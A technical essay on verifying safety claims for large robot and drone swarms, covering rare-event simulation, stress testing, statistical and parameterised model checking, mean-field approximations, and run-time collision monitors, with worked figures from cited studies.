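An error of a factor of two hardly matters for a safety claim, but subset simulation can be wrong by much more. Breitung describes a system that fails if either of two random inputs crosses its limit. One limit is five standard deviations from the average and the other is four, so almost all failures come from the second input, and the true probability is $3.17 \times 10^{-5}$. With a simple score, the method estimated this correctly. Breitung then kept the limits the same but changed the score so that it barely changed with the second input until that input was close to its limit. The samples now moved towards the first limit, and the estimate was $2.87 \times 10^{-7}$, about 110 times too low.

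Something similar could easily happen with a swarm. Strong wind pushes agents together gradually, so the smallest separation between them shrinks well before a collision. If a software fault stops the motors at a certain clock reading, the agents keep their normal distances until the motors stop. After the first stage, the algorithm would therefore keep the windy flights and discard most of the flights that were about to trigger the fault.

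The method can also miss failures that do give early warning, if there are several kinds and small changes to a flight rarely lead from one kind to another. In a test with four equally likely failure regions, only nine of Breitung's 50 runs found all four. *Niching Subset Simulation* (2022) repeated an estimate 100 times on a similar problem and got two clusters of answers, as one would expect if some runs missed the main failure region.

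Repeating the whole procedure with different scores and more flights per stage helps. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (Kanjilal and Bect, 2026) proposes a version that keeps samples in several directions at every stage. Simulating each known hazard separately and adding up the probabilities is probably safer. Breitung advises using subset simulation only if another method can confirm the result.

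### Searching for failures

Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks that people often group together as "testing in simulation": finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Only the estimated probability can be compared with the $10^{-9}$ in the claim.

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure. A learning program chooses the disturbances in each simulated flight, such as the gust at every second, and improves by trial and error. Its score for a flight is the sum of the logarithms of the disturbances' probabilities, with a large penalty if the flight ends without a failure. The program therefore learns to cause failures with the most likely disturbances it can find. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes collision avoidance for airliners as one of the method's first uses, and reports that researchers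 have since applied it to driverless cars and language models. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) cites a version for ships.

The most likely failure can account for a tiny part of the total failure probability. If the likeliest sequence of disturbances has a probability of $10^{-12}$ and a million others are half as likely, the total is about $5 \times 10^{-7}$. A search that finds no failures does not give a confidence bound on this total, because it does not sample flights at their natural frequency. One can measure how evenly the tests covered the possible disturbances, but that measure cannot be converted into a failure rate.

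Searches also struggle with large swarms, since the number of possible disturbance sequences grows exponentially with flight length and the number of agents. One remedy in the survey is to search for failures involving each agent separately, combine the results, and then learn a correction from the full simulation. This found more failures in a complex driving simulation. However, combining the results in a simple way can miss failures that arise only when several agents interact, which are the ones that matter most in a swarm.

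A search is still a good first step. It gives engineers specific faults to fix and provides the example failures needed to build $q$ for importance sampling. Testers can also search for attacks by letting the program choose from actions an attacker could take.

### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking suits the coherence and timing claims well because they involve less extreme probabilities. The tester writes a property in a formal language, for example that the order parameter never falls below 0.999 between forming up and landing. A program then simulates many random flights, checks each one against the property and reports the share that satisfy it. Unlike ordinary model checking, this covers only a sample of the model's behaviours.

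Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of runs needed for an error of at most $\varepsilon$, with a chance $\alpha$ of exceeding it:

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

Estimating a failure probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes about 18,400 runs. The number of runs is the same for ten agents as for a million, although each run takes longer with more agents. Halving the error quadruples the number of runs, so estimating the probability to within $10^{-9}$ would take about $2 \times 10^{18}$. When failures are that rare, the zero-failure bound needs far fewer runs.

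*Approximate verification of swarm-based systems* (Herd, Luck and colleagues, 2015) applies this approach to a small swarm robotics case study. It combines agent-based simulation with statistical checks at different levels of observation, so that properties of the group can be checked as well as those of its members.

Because every simulated flight has to end, simulation can check only some properties. An hour-long flight can show that two agents collided, but not that a scattered swarm would never have regrouped. *Quantitative analysis of multi-agent systems through statistical verification of simulation traces* (Herd, Miles and colleagues, 2018) describes this limit and extends the method by cutting the records of simulated runs into fragments and sampling from those.

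### Recent simulations of robot groups

Recent work on groups of robots mostly simulates failures that are common enough to estimate by plain simulation. *Market-Based Replanning for Safety-Critical UAV Swarms in Search and Rescue Missions* (Giacomossi, Haglund and colleagues, 2026) simulates eight drones that search a grid of 64 squares and bid for the squares of any drone that fails. When random faults affected a quarter of the drones, 93% of missions succeeded. This is useful evidence about how well the drones share out work, but a 7% failure rate is far higher than one in a billion.

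*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes* (2026) trained and tested drones that could fail at any time step. Changing the failure probability in the tests had little effect on the success rate. But the simulator picks each failing drone independently and always leaves at least one flying, so the results do not cover a gust or a software fault that brings down the whole team.

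A motion planner for boats suggests how rare-event methods could handle many agents. *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (2026) gives an example in which half of the randomly sampled paths for each of four boats hit an obstacle. Only one in 16 joint samples, which combine one path per boat, then avoids obstacles. With 20 boats, it would be about one in a million. The planner therefore discards each boat's colliding paths before combining the rest. A simulation that estimates failure probabilities could do the same, but it would have to correct for the discarded samples.

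*Increasing Determinism of All-vs-all Orbital Evolution Simulators* (2025) applies importance sampling to collisions among satellites and debris. It multiplies the probability of a collision by a chosen factor and, if the collision happens, divides the weight of the run by the same factor. This correction is for a single collision. If a run had many collisions, the factors would multiply, and the weights could become as unreliable as those in the gust example.

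### A probability in the model

All these methods estimate how often the simulated swarm fails. More runs reduce the sampling error, but they do nothing about a hazard that the model leaves out. Suppose a simulation correctly gives a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ per hour for every hazard it includes, and an omitted radio fault has a probability of $10^{-5}$ per hour. The true total is

$$10^{-9} + 10^{-5} = 0.000010001,$$

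about 10,000 times the simulated figure. As with a software update, even a small chance of such a fault can dominate the expected failure rate. To keep its contribution below the limit in the claim, the maker would have to be more than 99.99% sure that no such fault exists.

Small errors in the hazards the model does include can matter almost as much. In the gust example, the swarm failed at six standard deviations. If the standard deviation of real gusts is 10% larger than the model assumes, the failure probability rises from $10^{-9}$ to about $2.5 \times 10^{-8}$. Few weather records are good enough to rule out an error of that size in the most extreme gusts.

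### Checking a simulator against flights

Civil aviation has the most experience with this problem. To test collision avoidance systems, engineers first build an "encounter model", which describes how aircraft move when they come close to each other. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, they based the models for the current generation of systems on nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. The models also capture how the variables depend on each other, such as aircraft tending to fly faster at higher altitudes. The team developing one system, ACAS Xa, then flew 279 scripted encounters and used the data to correct and validate the simulators.

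A swarm has no such archive of radar tracks, so its maker has to collect the data. Phillips and colleagues measured packet loss and communication and computing times on eight drones outdoors, and a simulator could use such measurements instead of guesses. The maker should then use the simulator to predict the results of new flights whose data was not used to set it up. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* goes further and compares two simulators, one more detailed than the other, with real robots and a formal model.

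The amount of flight data limits what such a comparison can establish. *Dense Fixed-Wing Swarming using Receding-Horizon NMPC* (2025) assumed that small aircraft would stay within 0.35 metres of their planned paths, and checked this on 3,284 trajectories from 28 flights. If the trajectories were independent and none had exceeded the limit, the upper bound on the chance of exceeding it would be about 0.1%. But trajectories from the same flight share the same wind, and if only the flights were independent, the bound would be about 10%.

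The early stages of subset simulation provide a good test of the simulator because real flights can check them without a collision. Suppose the simulator predicts that the smallest separation will fall below 4 metres on one flight in ten, below 3 metres on one in 100, and below 2.2 metres on one in 1,000. A thousand real flights should then produce about 100, 10 and 1 of these events. If 40 flights fall below 3 metres, the simulator is wrong. If the counts match the predictions, the remaining six factors of 0.1 still depend on the model alone, and a mechanism not seen in any flight could dominate at those smaller separations.

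Defenders of simulation reasonably argue that its comparisons are more reliable than its absolute figures. Aviation authorities accept the "risk ratio", which is the probability of a near collision with the avoidance system divided by the probability without it. If the encounter model makes dangerous encounters half as common as they really are, both probabilities are halved and the ratio stays the same. A swarm maker could compare two versions of its software in this way, but the errors would not cancel if the model omitted a fault that only one version has.

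Aviation combines simulation with flight tests and monitoring after deployment. The collision avoidance system ACAS Xa went through nine months of operational flights, which revealed that parts of its alerting and tracking software needed changes. Once such a system is in service, it broadcasts a report every time it tells a pilot to manoeuvre, and researchers and regulators study these reports for problems the simulations missed.

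Breitung, who thinks "everybody knows that the numbers are wrong anyway", suggests that engineers should concentrate less on calculating probabilities and more on finding which combinations of conditions cause failure. This seems right for swarms. Even if a simulator gives the wrong probability for a collision in a crosswind with 200-millisecond message delays, a crew can recreate those conditions with a few widely spaced drones and see whether the drones start to converge.

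## Proving a property for every swarm size

Model checking revealed rounding faults in small groups of synchronising oscillators because it searches every behaviour of a model, whereas simulation only samples them. To draw conclusions about a million agents, an engineer also needs a reason why a result for a small swarm also holds for a large one.

### Model checking with two drones

Suppose two drones share one charging pad. Each drone is flying, waiting or charging, so the pair has nine combined states. A flying drone can start waiting, a waiting drone can land and start charging if the pad is empty, and a charging drone can take off again. Only one drone changes state at a time. The model checker begins with both drones flying and follows every possible change until it finds no new combined states.

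Engineers write the properties they want to check in temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment from now on", and $\mathbf{F}$ means "now or at some later moment". A safety property rules out something bad, such as both drones charging at once:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg(\text{charging}_A \wedge \text{charging}_B)$$

A recurrence property requires something good to keep happening, such as each drone charging again and again:

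$$\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,\text{charging}_A \;\wedge\; \mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,\text{charging}_B$$

The safety property holds, because the model checker can reach every combined state except the one in which both drones are charging. The recurrence property fails. In the model checker's counterexample, A waits forever while B repeatedly charges, flies, waits and gets back to the pad first. In a random simulation, A would usually get its turn after a few rounds, so a tester could easily miss this fault. Giving the pad to the drone that has waited longest would fix it, as long as neither drone stays in one state forever.

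This search quickly becomes impossible as the swarm grows. If each agent has ten states, $n$ agents have $10^n$ combined states. Ten agents have ten billion, and 80 agents have roughly as many as there are atoms in the observable universe.

### The alpha algorithm

The alpha algorithm keeps a group of robots together using only radio contact. Each robot drives forward and regularly checks which other robots are in range. If it detects fewer than $\alpha$ neighbours, it turns round. Once it detects enough neighbours again, it turns in a random direction, which prevents the group from collapsing in on itself.

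Dixon, Winfield and colleagues (2012), in *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, checked this algorithm with two and three robots. The robots move on a grid of at least 5 by 5 squares whose opposite edges join up. Each robot faces one of four directions, is either driving normally or trying to rejoin the group, and can hear any robot in the eight squares around it. On the smallest grid, one robot has 5 × 5 × 4 × 2 = 200 possible states, and three robots have 200³ = 8 million. Some checks with three robots took over an hour.

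The property was that each robot $i$ has enough neighbours in range infinitely often, written $\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,\text{connected}_i$. For two robots with $\alpha$ set to 1, the property held on every grid tried when both moved at the same time. But the robots could lose contact permanently if they took turns, or if one could take many steps before the other moved.

Dixon and colleagues concluded that simultaneous movement was the most realistic assumption, because the real robots move at almost the same speed and check their connections several times per step. Their reasoning is plausible, but they settled on this assumption after the other versions had failed. Measurements of how quickly real robots react to losing contact would strengthen the argument.

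With three robots, the property failed even when they all moved at the same time. In one counterexample, robots 1 and 2 are in the same column of the grid and robot 3 is in the next column. The table gives the row each robot is in, counting northwards:

| Step | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, heading north | 1, heading north | 0, heading south |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −1, out of range |
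| 2 | 2 | 3 | 0, now heading north |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

Robot 3 turns round but stays two rows behind forever, because all the robots move at the same speed. Robots 1 and 2 still have each other as neighbours, so neither turns back. Neither increasing the radio range to two squares nor setting $\alpha$ to 2 fixed this.

The counterexamples confirmed a flaw that the algorithm's designer, Nembrini, had already described. A robot or group connected to the rest by a single link can get lost when that link breaks. Dixon and colleagues reproduced the failures in a separate simulation and report that larger simulated swarms did not always stay together either.

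A successful check would not necessarily have proved that a larger swarm stays together. If four robots split into two pairs, each robot still has a neighbour, so the property holds with $\alpha$ set to 1 even if the pairs never meet again. To prove that the swarm stays together, an engineer would have to write a property about the largest connected group.

### Cutoffs

Checking swarms of two, three and four agents one after another never proves that a swarm is safe at every size. Apt and Kozen proved in 1986 that no general method can determine whether a swarm is safe at every size. A long enough line of simple agents can act as a computer, with each agent storing one symbol of its memory. If the agents are programmed to do something forbidden when the computation finishes, the swarm is safe at every size only if the computation never finishes. Turing proved that no procedure can determine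 this for every program.

Some kinds of swarm can still have a cutoff, a size at which one check settles the answer for all larger swarms. For the charging pad, the cutoff is two drones. Suppose that in a swarm of 1,000 drones, some sequence of moves ends with A and B both on the pad. If the other 998 drones were removed, A and B could still make the same moves, because the others can only block the pad and never help another drone land. The swarm of two would therefore have the same fault, but the model checker has shown that it does not. This reasoning would fail if the drones reacted to crowds, for example if a second drone could land whenever 50 were waiting.

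Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed a technique for establishing cutoffs. Two years later, they applied a newer version to the alpha algorithm in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*. On a 5 by 5 grid, their program took about nine minutes to find a cutoff of three robots and 15 seconds to check a swarm of that size. The property failed, so it fails for every swarm of three or more robots. Without a cutoff, they could have checked only small swarms, because the check for seven robots ran out of time.

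The method works only if the agents meet several restrictions:

- All agents follow the same rules and have a finite number of states.
- An agent can act alone, interact with the environment, or take part in an action that all agents perform together. It cannot single out another agent.
- Any agent can pause while the others continue.
- The environment is finite and looks the same to a swarm of any size. In the alpha model, it counts the robots in each square only up to $\alpha + 1$.
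- Additional agents never block an action that all agents have to perform together.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio acknowledge that only a small fraction of possible swarms meet their conditions, and some swarms have no cutoff. Their model also leaves out collision avoidance, so any number of robots can share a square. The grid stays the same size, so a million robots would average 40,000 per square. A result for "every size" in this model therefore covers ever denser swarms, whereas a real swarm would normally spread out as it grew.

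A failed check proves that a bad outcome is possible, but does not measure how likely it is. In the counterexample with three robots, two head east and one heads west. If each robot chose one of four directions at random, one would head the opposite way from the other two in about 19% of starts. With 20 robots, one would head the opposite way from the other 19 in about one start in 14 billion. Larger swarms may have other, more likely ways to fail.

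### Properties that appear only in larger swarms

Some group behaviours need a minimum number of agents. The beacon-seeking robots, for example, need at least five. In *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio define an emergence threshold as a size such that a property holds for every swarm of that size or larger. Smaller swarms may behave differently. Their method calculates a size beyond which adding agents cannot change whether the property holds, then checks the property once at that size. The result applies to all larger swarms. The method always gives an answer under their restrictions, which again include a finite arena.

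They tried it on a simplified version of the beta algorithm, which Nembrini designed to fix the flaw in the alpha algorithm. When a robot loses a neighbour, it counts how many of its other neighbours can still detect the lost robot, and turns back if fewer than $\beta$ can. They checked whether every robot knows it will eventually be permanently connected to all the others. This property failed at the calculated size of 16 robots, so it fails for every swarm of 16 or more.

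This result is weak evidence against the beta algorithm, because Kouvaros and Lomuscio set $\beta$ to 0. A count can't be less than zero, so if the robots follow the rule as published, they never turn back for a lost neighbour. Anyone who wants to use the algorithm would need to repeat the analysis with a higher $\beta$.

### How many faulty agents a protocol can tolerate

*Verifying Fault-tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, also by Kouvaros and Lomuscio, adds agents that may malfunction at any step. In the alpha algorithm, a faulty robot could get stuck in one direction, miscount its neighbours or fail to change mode. The working robots still met the connection property at every swarm size if one robot in four was faulty, but not if one in three was.

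This seems to contradict the earlier finding that the algorithm fails in every swarm of three or more, even without faults. The results apparently differ because the robots in the study of faults start out facing every possible direction between them, which rules out a start with two heading east and one heading west. An operator who relied on the favourable result would have to make sure that the robots' starting directions cover every possibility.

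Kouvaros, Lomuscio and Pirovano, in *Symbolic Synthesis of Fault-Tolerance Ratios in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, calculate the tolerable share of faulty agents directly. One of their examples resembles the charging pad. Any number of trains want to use one tunnel, and a controller should let in only one at a time. The property is that a train in the tunnel knows no other train is there. The analysis works as follows:

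1. Add a fault to the model: a train may get stuck in the tunnel when it should have left.
2. Find a cutoff for the model with faults. Here it is three trains.
3. For each swarm size up to the cutoff, work out the smallest share of faulty trains that can make the property fail.
4. Take the lowest of these shares. Here it is 33%, or one train in three.

The result sounds as if the controller could cope with anything less than a third of the trains being faulty, but the proof guarantees much less. The calculation is accurate only to within $1/d$, where $d$ is a number that the user chooses. Kouvaros and colleagues set $d$ equal to the cutoff, so the error for the trains can be as large as the result itself:

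| Example | Cutoff | Calculated share | Share that the proof guarantees is tolerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains sharing a tunnel | 3 | 33% | none |
| Robots carrying an object together | 2 | 50% | none |
| Alpha algorithm | 4 | 33% | below about 8% |

A guarantee of "none" makes sense for the trains, since one stuck train could plausibly cause as much trouble among a hundred trains as among three. A larger $d$ would give a more precise answer but require checking more and larger systems, and the alpha calculation already took 986 seconds.

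### Counting agents instead of tracking them

Identical agents in the same state are interchangeable, so a model can record how many agents are in each state instead of which ones. This is called a counting abstraction. With ten states per agent, it reduces the number of combined states enormously:

| Agents | Tracking each agent | Counting agents in each state |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 55 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 92,378 |
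| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 4.3 × 10¹² |
| 1,000,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 2.8 × 10⁴⁸ |

The last figure is still far too large to search, so the method behind the alpha algorithm's cutoff uses a coarser model. It follows a few agents in detail and records only which states the remaining agents occupy, not how many are in each. When one of these remaining agents leaves a state, the model allows for the state being empty or still occupied by others. A property that holds in this model holds for every larger swarm. If the property fails, the coarse model may have introduced a behaviour that no real swarm has, so Kouvaros and Lomuscio look for a cutoff.

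Lomuscio and Pirovano, in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, extended the approach to agents that act at random. In *Verifying Fault-Tolerance in Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, they analysed robots that search for food and carry it to a nest. At each step, a resting robot has a 50% chance of setting out, and a searching robot has a 30% chance of finding food. The fault is that a robot may drop its food on the way back. The program built a model with 2 million states in about 400 seconds, then took 5 seconds to check a property for swarms of any size.

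For each chance of dropping food, the analysis gives the highest probability that the robots deliver at least two units within a set number of steps. This is an upper limit on the swarm's performance, so it cannot show that a swarm will do at least that well. A safety case would need the lowest probability of success, or the highest probability of harm.

### Equations for very large swarms

If a swarm is very large, engineers can replace the counts with equations for the share of agents in each state. Suppose every drone now has its own charging pad. Flying drones land to charge at a rate $a$, and charging drones take off at a rate $b$. The share $x$ of drones that are charging then follows

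$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a(1-x) - bx.$$

If a flying drone lands once an hour on average and charging takes 20 minutes on average, $a$ is 1 per hour and $b$ is 3 per hour. The share of drones charging settles at $a/(a+b)$, or 25%. Solving this equation takes no longer for a million drones than for ten.

Thomas Kurtz proved in 1970 that such equations become exact as the population grows. Over any fixed period, the probability that the true share stays within a chosen distance of the solution approaches 1. The result requires that agents influence each other only through the shares in each state, and that the rates vary smoothly with these shares. Neither condition is likely to hold for a flock, where agents react to particular neighbours.

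In a finite swarm, the share typically deviates from the solution by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$. If the drones charge independently, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{x(1-x)/N}$. This is 4.3 percentage points for 100 drones. For a million drones, it is 0.04 points, or about 430 drones.

The theorem does not bound the probability of rare failures in a swarm of a particular size. Suppose a mission fails if more than 30% of the drones are charging at once. The equation predicts a steady 25%, which would mean the mission never fails this way. With 100 drones, however, the chance of exceeding 30% at any given moment is about 10%, and with 1,000 it is still about one in 7,000. Other results can bound such probabilities, but they need additional assumptions about how the agents behave.

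Some catastrophic failures also barely change the shares. Under the invented claim, ten crashes within a minute are catastrophic, but in a swarm of a million agents they lower the share of working agents by only 0.001 percentage points. A shared cause, such as a software fault that sends every drone to its pad at the same moment, can also produce a deviation from 25% that does not shrink as the swarm grows.

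### Comparing a model with simulators and real robots

The cloakroom study *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* tests how well different kinds of evidence agree, which Abeywickrama and colleagues call a corroborative approach. Five robots wander at random in a room 3.7 metres square, look for three carriers and take them to a deposit area. No robot may enter a red zone in front of the fire exit, and no more than one may be in the amber zone around it. The team ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator, ten in a more detailed one and five with real robots. Each trial lasted 200 seconds.

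They built a formal model of the whole group, with six states such as searching, picking up and avoiding an obstacle. Equations like the one for the charging drones describe the average number of robots in each state. With five robots, these averages are a rough guide at best. If each robot had a 25% chance of being in a given state, the share in that state would typically differ from 25% by 19 percentage points.

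All the methods agreed that the swarm breaks the fire exit rule. This was almost inevitable, because the robots had no way of recognising the exit. The methods differed much more on how long the robots spent where they should not be. In the model built from the simple simulator, a robot was in the red zone for 14 of 200 time steps, or 7% of the time. The detailed simulator and the real robots gave higher figures:

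| Average time per 200-second trial | Detailed simulator | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |
| One robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |

The real robots spent four times as long breaking the amber rule as the detailed simulator predicted. This figure is imprecise because there were only five trials and the cameras sometimes lost sight of a robot, for instance under a carrier. If both simulations had shown only rare violations, an assessor relying on them could have accepted a swarm that broke the rule much more often.

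*Autonomous Robotic Swarms* also fills the formal model with data from the simulators, so the model is not fully independent of them and contains their errors. The model checker searches every behaviour of this model, but not every behaviour of the robots' control program. The approach would provide stronger corroboration if one team derived the model from the program and another ran the simulations.

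The study also checked the cloakroom's 10% limit on stationary robots. In a group of five, a single stationary robot is 20%, so no robot may stop outside the deposit area for more than ten seconds. A requirement that makes sense for a hundred robots can therefore become much stricter in a small test. Robots in the simple simulator violated this limit too, but the team did not test the limit with real robots.

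### Learned controllers

Controllers that use neural networks are harder to verify in this way because they take in continuous measurements, such as distances and speeds, so an agent no longer has a finite number of states. One remedy is predicate abstraction, which replaces each measurement with the answers to a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the nearest drone is less than 2 metres away. *Parameterised Verification of Infinite State Multi-Agent Systems via Predicate Abstraction* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2017) combined this with methods for any number of agents and tried it on a version of the tunnel problem.

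*Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) addresses swarms of any size whose agents combine neural networks with explicit rules. In a drone, for example, a network might estimate where the neighbours are and a written rule might decide when to turn. Engineers would probably build a learned swarm more like this than like a model with four directions and two modes.

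A proof about a trained network applies only to that version. Retraining changes the network's behaviour, so the maker would have to repeat the proof, just as a software update can require new test flights. The proof also starts from the measurements that enter the network. If fog or a dirty lens distorts these measurements in a way the model leaves out, the drone can collide even though the proof is correct.

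### From the model to real robots

The usefulness of a proof depends on how accurate its model is, so each assumption in the model needs its own evidence. In particular, the robot's program has to match the modelled rules. In the cloakroom study, the simple simulator originally had no separate state for dropping off a carrier, and the designers added one after the verification engineers pointed out the omission. A similar mismatch between a model and a flight program could make a proof irrelevant without anyone noticing.

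The model's environment also has to be realistic enough for the property being checked. The alpha models contain no wind, slopes or uneven motors, and their grids wrap around at the edges. These simplifications matter more when a check succeeds than when it finds a counterexample. Engineers can try to reproduce a counterexample with real robots, but a successful check may miss things that the real swarm can do and the model cannot.

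Reliable communication is the assumption most likely to fail as the swarm grows. In the basic alpha models, a robot always hears every neighbour within a fixed range. Real radios lose messages, and may lose more when many agents share a channel. A maker could prove that a protocol works for every swarm size if messages arrive within 50 milliseconds, then find that they arrive on time with 100 agents but not with 10,000. The proof would still be valid, but it would not apply to the larger swarm. Test flights at increasing sizes should therefore measure message loss and delay, even if the protocol has a proof for every size.

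## Checking the run-time monitors that keep agents apart

Few swarm controllers are simple enough to prove safe, so engineers can add a run-time monitor. This is a small, separately checked component that tracks an agent in operation and overrides the main controller when the agent nears a safety limit, for example by making a drone brake. The main controller can then make mistakes, as long as the monitor reliably stops them from causing harm. Engineers call this design a Simplex architecture.

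### How a monitor changes the claim

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, derived a bound on how often a monitored system fails dangerously:

$$\text{failure rate} \le M + F \times P$$

$F$ is the rate at which the controller alone would breach the safety limit. $P$ is the probability that the monitor contains any fault that could make it miss a breach. $M$ is the rate of failures from parts the controller and monitor share.

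Suppose the controller would cause a collision once in 10,000 hours, and there is a one in 1,000 chance that the monitor is faulty. If the two share nothing, the bound on the collision rate is $10^{-7}$ per hour. If they share a satellite receiver whose errors cause a collision once in a million hours, the bound is $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour, and improving the monitor would hardly lower it.

Since all the agents carry the same monitor, either all of them have the fault or none do. Such a small $P$ is plausible only for a very simple program that engineers have verified formally. Even with flawless software, a collision monitor that relies on neighbours' radio messages can miss a drone whose messages do not arrive. Littlewood and Rushby therefore say that engineers should treat the match between a monitored quantity and the real danger as a question of reliability, not perfection.

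They also recommend monitoring the safety property itself rather than whether a component follows its specification. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling the fuel pumps was calculating the right commands but could not send them. For a swarm, this suggests monitoring the distances between agents rather than whether the flocking program follows its rules.

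A safety claim about the swarm also requires the agents' separate monitors to protect the group as a whole. In *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020) proved that, in their design, the whole group is safe if every agent's monitor preserves safety locally.

The monitor must also be able to enforce its decisions. In *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026) simulated a drone whose control program had been altered to fly it into a building. When that program was also responsible for applying the monitor's decisions, the drone hit the building in all ten runs. When a separate gate blocked the forbidden commands, the drone stopped about 6 metres short in all ten runs. The gate and the program ran on the same computer, so the simulation does not show that the gate would still work if that computer failed.

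### Collision checking with reachable sets

Phillips and colleagues built a monitor for small drones that exchange predictions of where they will be. Every half second, each drone does the following:

1. It takes its current position and velocity and allows for errors of 1.5 metres and 1.5 metres per second.
2. It calculates a box containing the places it could reach in the next four seconds. The first calculation covers the four seconds in one step and gives a large box. The program then repeatedly halves the step, which shrinks the box, until it has used about 5 milliseconds.
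3. It broadcasts the box and the time.
4. When another drone's box arrives, it checks that the box has not expired and whether it overlaps its own.
5. If the boxes overlap, it brakes and hovers until the ground station sends an all-clear.

The box, called a reachable set, only projects the drone's present motion forward, so it does not cover everything the drone could do. A drone that receives a new command a moment later may leave its box. If the next broadcast arrives, it corrects the error.

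Phillips and colleagues flew eight drones in two phases and recorded the longest time each task took:

| Task | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate the box | 16 ms | 5.3 ms |
| Broadcast it | 0.97 s | 2.77 s |
| Decode one message | 0.13 ms | 0.07 ms |
| Check one pair of boxes | 0.01 ms | 0.71 ms |

In the first phase, the calculation took three times its 5-millisecond limit. The program started another round of halving whenever time was left, even if the round could not finish in time. For the second phase, the team made the program predict how long each round would take before starting it.

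The drone's computer also limits the size of the swarm, because it must process one message from every other agent in each half-second period. If $T_v$ is the period, $\tau_{rs}$ and $\tau_e$ are the times to calculate and encode a box, and $\tau_d$ and $\tau_c$ are the times to decode and check one, the largest possible swarm is

$$N \le \frac{T_v-\tau_{rs}-\tau_e}{\tau_d+\tau_c}+1.$$

Phillips and colleagues calculate a limit of 3,968 agents from the first-phase times. The slower overlap checks in the second phase reduce it to about 630. The researchers stress that this limit accounts only for computing, and that the radio network would fail with far fewer agents.

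### The evidence from 140 forced collisions

The ground station tried to force collisions by ordering all the drones to the same point at the same height. The monitor detected all 140 attempts, on average 3.2 seconds before the drones would have collided. If the attempts were independent, the zero-failure bound on the chance of missing an attempt is about 2.1%. But drones on the same flight share the weather, the radio channel and the order to converge. If only the six swarm flights count as independent, the bound is about 39%.

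The paper is inconsistent about how the collision attempts relate to the flights. Its abstract mentions 140 vehicle flights "including 6 swarm flights" of eight drones, which would account for only 48 of the 140. Elsewhere it describes 140 flights across six swarm deployments, and the results describe 140 attempts to force a collision. An assessor would need a list of each order to converge, with its flight and number of drones.

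All the attempts also involved the same kind of mistake and started from a slow formation. They are good evidence that the monitor works on real drones outdoors, but much weaker evidence that it works in a fast flock or when a drone broadcasts a wrong position.

### Lost and late messages

On average, each drone received only about 60% of the messages it should have. Phillips and colleagues calculate that at least one of five messages will nevertheless arrive with a probability of

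$$1-0.4^5 \approx 99\%.$$

This assumes that losses are independent. Suppose instead that the radio is completely blocked 20% of the time, in spells of several seconds, and loses a quarter of its messages the rest of the time. The average loss is still 40%, but the chance of losing all five is about 20% instead of 1%.

Radio losses tend to come in bursts. In *Reliable Communication and Latency Bound Generation in Wireless Cyber-Physical Systems*, Munir, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested 48 low-power radios in a building for 21 days. Of the links that delivered 99% of their packets, over 23% lost more than 50 in a row at some point. Radios on moving drones may behave differently, so a swarm maker should measure how many seconds the bursts last in flight.

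The five messages must also arrive in time. Phillips and colleagues' formula for choosing the interval between messages adds the broadcast delay to the four-second prediction, but their derivation requires subtracting it. With a typical delay of half a second, the fifth message arrives 2.5 seconds after the drone sends the first. If the first message predicted a collision at the end of the four seconds, 1.5 seconds remain, but a drone flying at 10 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs two seconds to stop. With the longest recorded delay, the fifth message would arrive after the collision.

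The monitor brakes if boxes overlap, but not if a neighbour's messages stop. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026) recommends that a swarm monitor with missing evidence report "unknown" rather than treat silence as safe. But braking whenever messages stop would be impractical on this network. If a drone braked after missing four messages in a row from any neighbour, a 40% loss rate would trigger braking about every five seconds in a swarm of eight, even if losses were independent. Better radios would probably improve safety more than a better collision algorithm would.

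### An isolated monitor for faults inside a drone

Giacomossi and colleagues designed a monitor that deals with faults in the drone itself. It runs on separate hardware with its own wiring to the flight computers, so a crash or a flood of messages in the swarm software cannot block it. If a motor or the battery malfunctions, the monitor limits the drone's speed. If satellite positioning becomes too inaccurate, it lands the drone, and if the radio link fails, it sends the drone back to base. It also reports the drone's condition so that other drones can take over its tasks. The extra hardware restricts the design to drones heavier than about 10 kilograms.

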